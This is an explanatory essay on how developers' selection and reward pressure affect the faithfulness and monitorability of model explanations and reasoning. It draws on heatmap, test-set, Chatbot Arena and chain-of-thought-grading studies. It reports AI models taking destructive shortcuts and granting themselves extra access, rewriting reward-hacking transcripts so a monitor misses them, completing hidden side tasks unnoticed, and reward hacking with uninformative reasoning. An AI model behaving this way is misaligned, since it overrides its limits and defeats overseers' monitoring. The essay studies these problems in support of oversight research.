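There is direct evidence about how human readers judge rationales. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models' explanations of their own answers are highly plausible but that their faithfulness is doubtful. They cite work by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues showing that people often find these explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong. They also cite Ajwani and colleagues, who call this effect "adversarial helpfulness".

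In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta and colleagues asked people and language models to rate how plausible possible answers to commonsense questions were. They collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from models, covering 200 question-answer pairs. Some raters saw arguments for the answer, against it, or both, all written by a language model. The arguments shifted the ratings of both people and models, and could lead people towards less plausible conclusions. People should be hard to mislead about common sense, so the researchers suspect that the risk is greater in technical subjects.

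This experiment tested whether readers accept an answer, not whether an explanation is faithful. As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, an explanation of a wrong answer can accurately describe bad reasoning. A developer would want to see such an explanation, and would ideally find it unconvincing. But the experiment does show why a persuasive rationale is weak evidence about the model. If a language model can write effective arguments both for and against the same answer, readers can't tell from an argument's quality what led the model to choose that answer.

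Rationales are also difficult to check by the usual method of deleting the words they cite. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model may still report a sentiment when no words expressing one remain, because it can rely on information learned in training. An unchanged answer could therefore mean either that the rationale was false or that the model switched to other information once the cited words were gone. Asking a model for an explanation can also change its answer.

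How convincing a rationale is also depends on who reads it. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. A developer without medical training could be misled in the same way when comparing two versions of a diagnostic model by their explanations. The version with the more convincing explanations may only be better at writing them, and the developer would need the correct diagnoses to check whether it also diagnoses better.

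## How strong is the selection that human inspection applies?

Because appearance is an unreliable guide to faithfulness, it matters how strongly developers select for it. Keeping the better-looking of two heatmaps has very little effect, but editing the training data after every disappointing heatmap for months may have a large one.

### One choice among many candidates

Information theory measures choices in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A choice of one candidate out of *n* carries at most

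log₂(*n*) bits

which is 3.3 bits for ten candidates and 4.3 for twenty. This limits what a choice can do. Suppose that one retrained network in a million happens to use the metal marker in a way that no heatmap registers. A developer who picks one of ten networks has at most a ten-in-a-million chance of ending up with such a network, whatever rule they follow, because that is the most the chance can be that the ten include one at all. Choosing among *n* candidates can make a property at most *n* times as common as it was among the candidates.

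Training on heatmaps has no such limit. A penalty applied to 1,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels uses about 50 million gradient values in each pass through the data, and the training procedure adjusts every weight in response.

Whether a choice does any good depends on how looks and faithfulness are related. As an illustration, give every candidate explanation a score *L* for looks and a score *F* for faithfulness. Assume that both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is *ρ*. Then

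*F* = *ρ* × *L* + √(1 − *ρ*²) × *E*

where *E* covers everything about faithfulness that has nothing to do with looks. The developer chooses by *L* alone, so the average of *E* stays at zero, and the chosen explanation's expected faithfulness is *ρ* times its expected looks. With a correlation of 0.3, the best-looking candidate has these average scores:

| Candidates | Bits, at most | Looks | Faithfulness |
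|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

Choosing the best-looking of ten candidates helps, because the winner is more faithful than a typical candidate about 68% of the time. But it is 1.54 standard deviations above average in looks and only 0.46 in faithfulness, so anyone who assumes that faithfulness improved as much as looks will overestimate the gain more than threefold. If the correlation between looks and faithfulness were zero, the choice would improve looks just as much without improving faithfulness, and a developer who saw only the heatmaps could not tell the difference. The same arithmetic applies to choosing among retrained networks, with independence from the marker in place of faithfulness.

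In this model, choosing the best-looking explanation doesn't weaken the link between looks and faithfulness. An explanation with a looks score of 1.54 has an expected faithfulness of 0.46 whether it scored highest of ten or was the only one made. A reader who knew the correlation could discount the looks score accordingly, but developers rarely know it.

Normal distributions also leave out candidates that look good for a bad reason. Suppose that one of twenty explanation methods merely traces the edges in an image and always produces the most attractive picture. A developer who picks by looks will choose it every time, compared with 5% of the time for one who picks at random. Choosing one method from twenty amounts to 4.3 bits of selection, which is enough to do real damage if the bad candidate is already in the set.

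### Edits made in response to an explanation

The limit of log₂(*n*) is useful only when the candidates don't depend on the developer's preferences, as with random restarts. Edits do depend on them, because the developer designs an edit after reading an explanation. If every training image contains the marker, the developer can produce a network trained without it in a single step by painting over it, which no number of restarts could do.

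A developer can also choose from far more edits than retrained networks. Painting over any combination of the 49 regions that Zech and colleagues used gives 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, possible edits, so picking one can carry up to 49 bits. A developer choosing among ten networks at a time would need about 15 successive rounds to match that, with each round starting from the previous winner. Developers can also change the labels, the scoring program or the training method. The bound still holds for all these options together, but it is too loose to be reassuring.

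Most of the information in an edit comes from what the developer knows about X-rays, and an edit can improve the model far more than a lucky restart would. It can also improve the heatmap far more than it improves the model, as painting over the marker may do, so there is no reason to expect the correlation of 0.3 for restarts to hold for edits.

Through training, a single human decision can also affect many episodes, or attempts at a task. When Anthropic piloted Claude Mythos Preview internally in early 2026, the model sometimes took destructive shortcuts or gave itself more access than it should have. Anthropic responded by adding several training environments that provoke such behaviour and penalise it. The training procedure then applied a handful of human decisions in every episode in those environments. Anthropic developed the environments without repeatedly checking them against its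 evaluations. It warns that frequent iteration against evaluations, using "interventions with many degrees of freedom", could overfit a model to them much as training on them would.

Anthropic also tested how well a directed search can evade a monitor. It took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. With one attempt each, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack was still flagged often enough to count as a severe issue. Mythos Preview then got up to ten rounds of five variants and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. This brought about 40% of the hacks below that threshold.

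A blind choice among 50 rewrites applies at most 5.6 bits of selection. If each round started from the best variant of the last, the search could have followed nearly 10 million different paths, which raises the limit to 23 bits, and the monitor's written reasons gave further information about what to change. Anthropic does not report how 50 blind rewrites would have done, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of feedback. Anthropic considers the setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against this monitor. A developer who edits the data, looks at the new heatmap and edits again gets the same sort of feedback, though developers aren't trying to fool their own heatmaps either.

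### What happened to reused test sets

Machine learning researchers have been running a version of this loop for decades, with test scores in place of explanations. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends the usual rule of keeping the test data in a "vault" until the very end. Once researchers have seen a test score and used it to design the next model, that model is no longer independent of the test data, so the statistical guarantee behind its score no longer holds.

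*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) distinguishes an experimenter who designs all the models before testing any from one who sees each result before designing the next model. Designing them all first is fairly harmless if the test set is large. On 10,000 images, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the best of 1,000 equally good models would appear only about one point better than it is. In theory, the overestimate can be much larger when each design draws on earlier scores, and many researchers suspected that years of work on the same few datasets had produced models fitted to the quirks of those datasets.

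In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues checked for overfitting by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of photographs that thousands of papers had used. They followed the original procedures for collecting images as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) recounts that slight differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop. The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets of images, whereas heavy overfitting should have scrambled the ranking.

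Roelofs and colleagues looked at about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams submit models, see their scores on one part of the test data and are finally ranked on another. They found little sign of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this result deeply surprising, given that thousands of teams may enter the same competition.

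Later studies measured the effects of smaller searches. Developers tuning hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains, may settle on a configuration that scores better on validation data but does worse on new data than one they had already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found none of this in about 60% of searches and at least some in the rest.

Fregonara and colleagues tested what happens when researchers break the rule and choose models directly by test score. They trained 36,000 models, covering 40 combinations of architecture and task, with tasks ranging from recognising digits to judging grammar. In each run they drew 30 random configurations and compared the model that did best on the validation data with the one that did best on the test data. Choosing by test score inflated the results for all 40 combinations. On four of the five tasks,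 three configurations were enough for the inflation to show. But the inflation was often small compared with other sources of variation, such as which examples were in the test set, and in many cases both methods picked the same model. When the researchers chose every model by test score, the ranking of the architectures barely changed.

They also trained models directly on the test data to make sure that overfitting was possible. These models reached 100% accuracy on the image tasks and at least 98.9% on the language tasks. Picking one model in 30 had a mild effect compared with this near-total memorisation, which supports MacDermott's view that validation is much gentler than training.

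Chance may be more likely to mislead a developer who chooses models by inspecting explanations than one who reuses a test set, because a person may read only twenty heatmaps, while test sets usually contain thousands of examples. Fregonara and colleagues point out that choosing by a noisy score works as long as the real differences between models are larger than the chance ones. Suppose ten networks all depend on the marker equally, and each would show heat on the lung in half of all images. A developer who reads 20 heatmaps per network can expect the best network to show heat on the lung in about 67% of them. With 10,000 heatmaps per network, the figure would be about 51%.

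The test-set studies also measure only one way selection can go wrong. A test score is a noisy measurement of something developers want, which is accuracy on images of the same kind. A heatmap's appearance measures something other than whether the explanation is right, and inspecting more heatmaps doesn't change that. In the experiments by Recht and colleagues, accuracy fell mainly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones, and reusing the test set contributed little. For explanations, the difference between looking right and being right could likewise do more harm than repeated inspection.

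A single developer who chooses by test score can still mislead people who compare the result with more careful work. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Koleiev and colleagues in which one model, deliberately tuned on the test data, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta's private tests on Chatbot Arena are a case where only some competitors can choose their best result. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. The score reflects what people prefer, as does judging a heatmap by its appearance.

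*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests. It found an unstated policy that let a few companies, mostly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many variants in private and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested its 27 variants within a single month. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose this.

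In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%. They also submitted private variants to the real Arena, and report that being able to keep the best one gives a systematic advantage there too.

The best-of-*n* formula gives rough estimates for other numbers of variants. If choosing the best of ten variants gains 100 points, the scores of single variants must have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Choosing the best of 27 would then gain about 130 points, and the best of three about 55. Among other remedies, Singh and colleagues propose limiting companies to, for example, three variants at a time, which would remove a little under half of the advantage of testing ten. They also want the Arena to publish every score permanently, which would stop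 companies from hiding how many variants they had tried, though they could still choose the best one.

Part of such a gain may be real. If half of the variance in scores came from lasting differences in quality and half from luck with the voters, a winner that appeared 100 points better would on average be 50 points better, and the other 50 would disappear with the next batch of votes. Choosing the best of several variants can therefore improve the model that the company's users receive and still distort the published comparison with a rival that submitted only one model.

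Here too, training on data from the Arena had a larger effect than picking a winner. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That would be a gain of about 200 points on a scale like the Arena's. The comparison is loose because the two effects were measured on different tests.

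### Reasoning exposed to the reward by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested weak selection pressure by accident. Both try not to reward or punish a model's written reasoning, but both discovered that the reward had depended on it in a small share of training.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview reports a technical error that gave the code that calculated the reward access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was limited to office work, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

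Exposing a model's reasoning to the code that assigns rewards doesn't necessarily put selection pressure on that reasoning. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same reward whatever the reasoning looks like. But in some cases the code included preference models, which predict what people would like and could have responded to the style or content of the reasoning. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning.

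In the SHADE-Arena test, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never succeeded while writing long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. The exposure may explain this increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and it did no better than they did in some versions of a similar test.

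Anthropic later revised its estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's figures for August: 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz calls these lower bounds, because the company had several times thought it had removed nearly all the leaks and then found more. According to his summary, Anthropic now believes, citing SHADE-Arena, that the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful.

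If that is right, reward pressure in about one episode in twenty was enough to matter. But the evidence is weak, because nobody has reported training the same model without the leak. The model with the most exposure was also much more capable than older models, so comparing it with them can't separate the effect of exposure from the effect of ability.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic could easily have caught the larger error by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. That error affected 8% of episodes, so 100 samples would almost certainly have included several affected ones. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also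 proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's training discourages its models from writing down their reasoning, but that the accidental exposure isn't the main cause. He puts more weight on another unintended pressure, which spreads from the models' ordinary answers because they sometimes do their thinking there too.

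The same essay praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect the problem automatically, scanned its past training runs and found it had made the same kind of mistake. In some runs, the graders, which are language models whose scores help set the reward, could read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was involved in 1.5% of attempts.

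OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, which again left the measure unchanged, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

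Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying the models. No large effect on the graders or on monitorability showed up, and one would have if it existed.

The remaining concern is effects too small for these checks to detect. Two graders that can't see the reasoning will sometimes disagree just because their instructions are worded slightly differently. If they disagree on 3% of scores, nobody would notice if seeing the reasoning changed another 1%. But those changes could add up over a very large training run.

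Redwood gives the example of a model whose reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that lowers the reward only in those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The monitorability measure then wouldn't change, and OpenAI would have lost the evidence it most wanted to see. Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

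The review multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% to estimate how rare the punished attempts would be, and gets 1.5 in 10,000. The correct answer is 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood argues that OpenAI's training may be so large that even this fraction of it exceeds the training in almost all published experiments on how quickly monitorability declines. Because the correct fraction is ten times smaller, the training run would have to be ten times larger than the incorrect figure implies for the comparison to hold. In a run of ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which Redwood gives as a possible size, about 150 million tokens would be affected. OpenAI keeps the real size secret, so outsiders can't check whether the argument still holds.

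OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately let reasoning affect the reward. All but one of them had more affected samples than any of its released models. The properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties but doubts that it extends to rare admissions of bad intent, which might disappear at a different rate. Redwood adds that its overall agreement relies partly on trust, because OpenAI didn't share the evidence for some of its statements.

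A fraction of 1.5 in 100,000 would be 150 attempts in a run of ten million, a number people could remove by hand. If a team read a model's transcripts and removed 150 with alarming reasoning before training the next model on the rest, it would filter about as many examples as the grader punished in Redwood's scenario. The effect on the next model could be quite different, because removing an example doesn't train the model against it the way a low reward does. Companies already automate some of this filtering. Anthropic says that filters with access to the reasoning screened some of the older models' transcripts it used to train Mythos Preview.

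The accidents don't show that human inspection is harmless. OpenAI had the weights, the training records and the means to repeat a run, and it couldn't rule out an effect that appears only in rare statements. A developer who reads explanations, makes changes and sees no decline in faithfulness usually has much weaker evidence than OpenAI had.

### Experiments on developers

Researchers could measure this selection directly by varying whether developers see explanations while they work, then testing how faithful the finished models' explanations are. Participants in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues rated finished models but could not change them. Ribeiro and colleagues let people change a model, but measured its accuracy rather than the faithfulness of its explanations. Neither design can show whether repeated inspection makes explanations more or less faithful, and the evidence from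 test sets, leaderboards and graders is only indirect.

A better experiment could give many teams a fixed amount of time and the same X-ray data, flawed by a planted marker. Some teams would see heatmaps after each round of training, and others would see only test scores. A third group would see heatmaps from a network with scrambled weights, to separate the value of the information from the effect of having a picture to improve. Afterwards, researchers who knew about the marker would measure how much each network used it and whether the network's heatmaps showed this.

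If the true effect were as large as in the best-of-ten illustration, 0.46 standard deviations, such an experiment would need about 74 teams in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. Kaur and colleagues, by comparison, observed 11 data scientists. AI agents could replace human teams at much lower cost, and Bertran and colleagues used them to run nearly 5,000 analyses, but an agent may not find the same heatmaps convincing as a person does.

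## When does pressure on written reasoning make it less informative?

The effect of inspection depends on what kind of reasoning developers favor as well as how strongly they favor it. A strong preference for reasoning in full sentences may do no harm. But even a weak preference against reasoning that admits to cheating could remove the sentences a developer most needs.

### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

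Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, propose a way to predict the effect before training starts. They split the reward into two parts:

total reward = reward for the output + reward for the reasoning text

The two parts are aligned if the text reward favours writing down the reasoning that leads to a high-scoring output, and in conflict if it penalises doing so. They are orthogonal if the model can earn the text reward equally well with or without that reasoning in the text. The framework predicts that only conflicting rewards make the reasoning harder to monitor.

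In one of the tasks Kaufmann and colleagues used, a language model keeps track of coin flips. A made-up version shows why the direction matters. A coin starts heads up, and the prompt gives thirty instructions, each to turn it over or leave it alone. The model earns a reward of 1 for naming the final side correctly. Suppose it is right 95% of the time if it notes the coin's side after every instruction, and 50% of the time if it guesses. It could also keep notes in a code, writing "fine" for heads and "good" for tails. The average rewards are as follows.

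| Reward on the text | Open notes | Coded notes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Aligned: +0.2 for stating the side after every step | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Orthogonal: +0.2 for full English sentences | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| In conflict: −0.2 for writing "heads" or "tails" | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| In conflict: −0.6 for writing "heads" or "tails" | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

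The code earns more reward than open notes only when the rewards conflict. But the model has to happen to use the code before training can reinforce it. Until then, it can keep its open notes and accept the small penalty, or respond to the large one by guessing and get half the answers wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards reduced monitorability but were also harder to optimise. The difficulty of optimising them is mildly reassuring, because it means a model may fail to learn concealment even when concealment would earn more reward. However, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that a model trained strongly against a monitor can learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

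Most of what developers want from reasoning has little to do with which outputs earn a reward. A preference for readable text, for example, is usually orthogonal to the reward, since a model can describe a good or a bad plan in clear English. Disapproval of stated bad intent can conflict with it. In the imagined case of a language model that diagnoses pneumonia from the metal marker on X-rays, rewarding the model for not mentioning the marker creates a conflict as long as the marker helps it diagnose correctly. If the developer first removes the marker from the images, the conflict disappears because the model can no longer use the marker.

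The same request can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on how training rewards the outputs. This is another reason to repair the data or the environment before objecting to the text. It also makes the framework hard to apply to unknown faults, because a developer who doesn't know that training rewards a bad behaviour can't tell that a preference about the text conflicts with that reward.

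### How DeepSeek made its model's reasoning readable

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, changed a model's reasoning largely because of how the reasoning read. Its model R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning in the right place. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

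Before starting reinforcement learning on its next model, R1, DeepSeek trained its base model to imitate curated examples of reasoning. To create them, it had R1-Zero attempt each of thousands of problems several times and kept the attempts with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results.

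The report says DeepSeek made R1's reasoning read like a person's thoughts mainly for the sake of the product, because users find such reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that such patterns "may elicit unwarranted trust from users" and says that the vivid style mostly reflects its own engineering.

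It also added a reward for using one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

A correct answer to a mathematics problem receives a reward of 1, so writing 5% of the words in another language lowers the expected reward as much as a five-percentage-point drop in the chance of being right. A model would therefore lose reward by switching languages if this improved its reasoning only slightly, but it would still switch if the improvement were large.

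Later, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 more reasoning examples, filtering out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. In the final stage, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, but the harmlessness reward model scored the reasoning too. The harmlessness reward is the part of the training most likely to create a conflict, because it can penalise the content of the reasoning as well as its style.

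The scores at each stage come from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the report. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and Codeforces is a programming competition site.

| Stage | AIME | CNMO | GPQA | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 1,444 |
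| After the curated examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 |
| After training with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 1,687 |
| After the filtered examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 1,746 |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |

The 19-point fall on AIME may not be due to readability. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the small number of curated examples, and the model at that stage had also started again from the base model, without R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The final model still scores lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA, but by then DeepSeek had changed too much to tell how much of the gap is due to readability.

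DeepSeek ran a cleaner comparison by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. The reward kept the language of the reasoning consistent, whereas it gradually became more mixed without the reward. Mathematics scores were about the same in both cases, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

Other researchers disagree about whether reasoning in a single language lowers accuracy. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, blocked the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English when it answered mathematics problems in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on one test but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, report that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably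 improved accuracy. These experiments restrict which words a finished model can use, whereas DeepSeek's reward changes the model itself, so they are only a rough guide to how such training affects accuracy. They suggest that a preference for one language can sometimes conflict with accuracy.

DeepSeek measured accuracy and language, but not whether the readable reasoning was as faithful as the original. R1-Zero's original text led to its answer, while the rewritten version only had to describe the same solution attractively. A model that imitates such rewrites might learn to write pleasant text that has little to do with its answers. But R1 then went through reinforcement learning, which favours text that helps the model reach correct answers, so it may have come to actually reason in the new style. Wang and colleagues found that the mix of scripts in the text closely matched the mix in a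 model's internal activity. Nobody has reported whether R1's internal activity shifted to one language when its text did.

Some evidence suggests that readability and faithfulness can improve together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised a legibility score by 1.5 points, while training for correct answers alone lowered it by 2.1. This suggests that faithful reasoning tends to be easier to read, but it doesn't show that making reasoning easier to read makes it faithful.

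Most companies that release their models' weights also start reasoning training from curated examples, and some filter those examples for more than style. The developers of Qwen3, a Chinese model family, removed examples whose reasoning showed guesswork. Suppose 200 of 1,000 correct examples are guesses, and the written reasoning reveals this in half of them. The filter removes those 100 and leaves 900 examples, including 100 guesses that look like proper reasoning. If later training still rewards guessing, the model will have trained on hidden guesses but no visible ones. The filter works well only if it also removes most of the hidden guesses.

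### Asking for shorter reasoning

Developers also want shorter reasoning, since longer reasoning is slower and more expensive to generate. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models with different forms of length pressure: a hard limit, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. They used three target lengths, which brought the total to 15 trained models.

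To measure faithfulness, they asked other language models to predict a model's answer to a new question from its answer to a similar one, with and without its reasoning on the first question. The score is

(accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 80% with it, the reasoning provides a third of the possible improvement.

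This score was significantly lower in 11 of the 15 trained models. In one of the worst cases, the reasoning became about 70% shorter and the score fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But another model's reasoning became 65% shorter and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter text can be just as informative.

The scores fell mainly because the models' answers became less consistent, not because the text left things out. Across the 15 models, the change in score correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at only 0.46 with the change in length. Before the training, one model that used patient records to predict diabetes did so for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for 1% of the others, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. Afterwards, it predicted diabetes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning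 still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but the faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A developer who only read the text could easily have missed the change, because the explanation stayed much the same while the predictions changed.

Monitorability declined less. When a user's opinion or a misleading hint changed an answer, the trained models mentioned the influence about as often as before, except under very heavy compression. This contrasts with the brief-reasoning model that Anwar and colleagues had to repair. Monitorability probably declined less because mentioning a hint takes one sentence, which fits into almost any budget, while explaining a difficult diagnosis may take thousands of words. Length pressure conflicts with the output reward once the budget is too small for the reasoning the task needs.

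### Does clean reasoning mean that someone cleaned it?

Some companies' models write much more readable reasoning than others, and in 2026 researchers argued about why. One side held that training on outcomes makes a model's vocabulary drift, because nothing rewards it for staying close to ordinary language. On this view, unusually readable reasoning suggests that the company has put pressure on the text, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic was the main example because of its accidental exposures and because its newer models learned from transcripts of older ones whose reasoning the company had trained directly.

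The other side argued that reinforcement learning tends to preserve the style a model starts with, so a model whose reasoning starts out readable can stay that way without further pressure. They saw OpenAI's o3 as the exception, because its reasoning included phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Models from Google and several Chinese companies wrote reasoning much closer to English, although outsiders don't know what pressure those companies applied either.

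Shorthand that looks like a new language may be an imitation of human notes. When DeepSeek V3.2 solves puzzles about animals, it may shorten "dog" to "Dg" and "fish" to "Fs", even though each abbreviation takes two tokens and the full word takes one. A passage of 92 tokens in this shorthand would have taken 89 with the words written out. The model also makes mistakes in Chinese that people make when typing by sound. Both habits are common in human notes, but neither would help a model invent a more efficient language.

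The evidence about o3 is harder to interpret. Most of its meaningless repetition seems to have come from safety training, which used examples of reasoning and so put direct pressure on the text, making it less readable. Earlier versions had few of these repetitions but had already given some ordinary words new meanings, which supports the claim about drift. The problem has continued in newer models. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin script, up from 0.016% in GPT-5.

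Even the best-known example of drift is uncertain. DeepSeek's account suggests that R1 mixes languages less than R1-Zero, but Li and colleagues found mixed languages in 27.1% of R1's answers to Chinese mathematics problems and only 10.9% of R1-Zero's. They think their result may differ from DeepSeek's because they always chose the model's most likely next word, while DeepSeek didn't.

Because so little is known about how companies train their models, the style of a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how training shaped it. Clean text doesn't prove to a developer that inspection has distorted the reasoning, nor does strange text prove that inspection hasn't affected it.

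### When only the output reward is wrong

Reasoning can also fail to reveal a fault when nobody has read or rewarded it. Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested this in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and Nemotron 3 Nano from NVIDIA, on three tasks. For each task, they trained one copy of the model with a correct reward and another with a faulty one, which rewarded something other than what the prompt asked for. The last two columns give the average share of outputs that counted as reward hacking.

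| Task in the prompt | What the faulty reward favoured | Correct reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Scoring Gemini's response above Claude's | 0% | 98% |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing at least one | 14% | 62% |

Both rewards depended only on the output. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal. On average, it flagged the reasoning behind only 18% of the hacking outputs. Models that wrote up to three times the word limit had mostly reasoned about staying within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor did slightly better on the length and coding tasks but no better on the judging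 task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company had made each response.

The models might have avoided mentioning the faulty goal because it contradicted the prompt. Yan and Hewitt checked this by repeating the length task without stating a limit. Detection got worse for two of the three models and better for the third, so the goal can be hard to detect even when it doesn't openly contradict the prompt. They also gave reasoning from the trained models to the original, untrained ones. The original models exceeded the word limit about as often when the reasoning merely listed many topics to cover as when it openly stated the goal. Reasoning can therefore contribute to a fault without giving a reader any obvious sign of it.

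The paper's results are better described as monitorability staying low while the hacking grew, although its title says that faulty rewards degrade monitorability. The models didn't start by describing these hacks openly and then stop. Exceeding a word limit or favouring Gemini needs little reasoning, so the models could learn these habits without writing about them. A hack that required careful planning might leave clearer traces.

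Yan and Hewitt's proposed remedy starts with finding out what the reward really favours. During a first training run, they saved outputs to 50 questions every ten steps, along with the rewards. They gave the five questions with the most varied rewards to a language model, which proposed eight descriptions of the reward. They kept the description that, when added to the prompt, most improved the original model's reward. In a second training run, half of the attempts had this description in the prompt. The model then learned from those attempts as if the description had not been there, so that it would mention the real goal without being told it.

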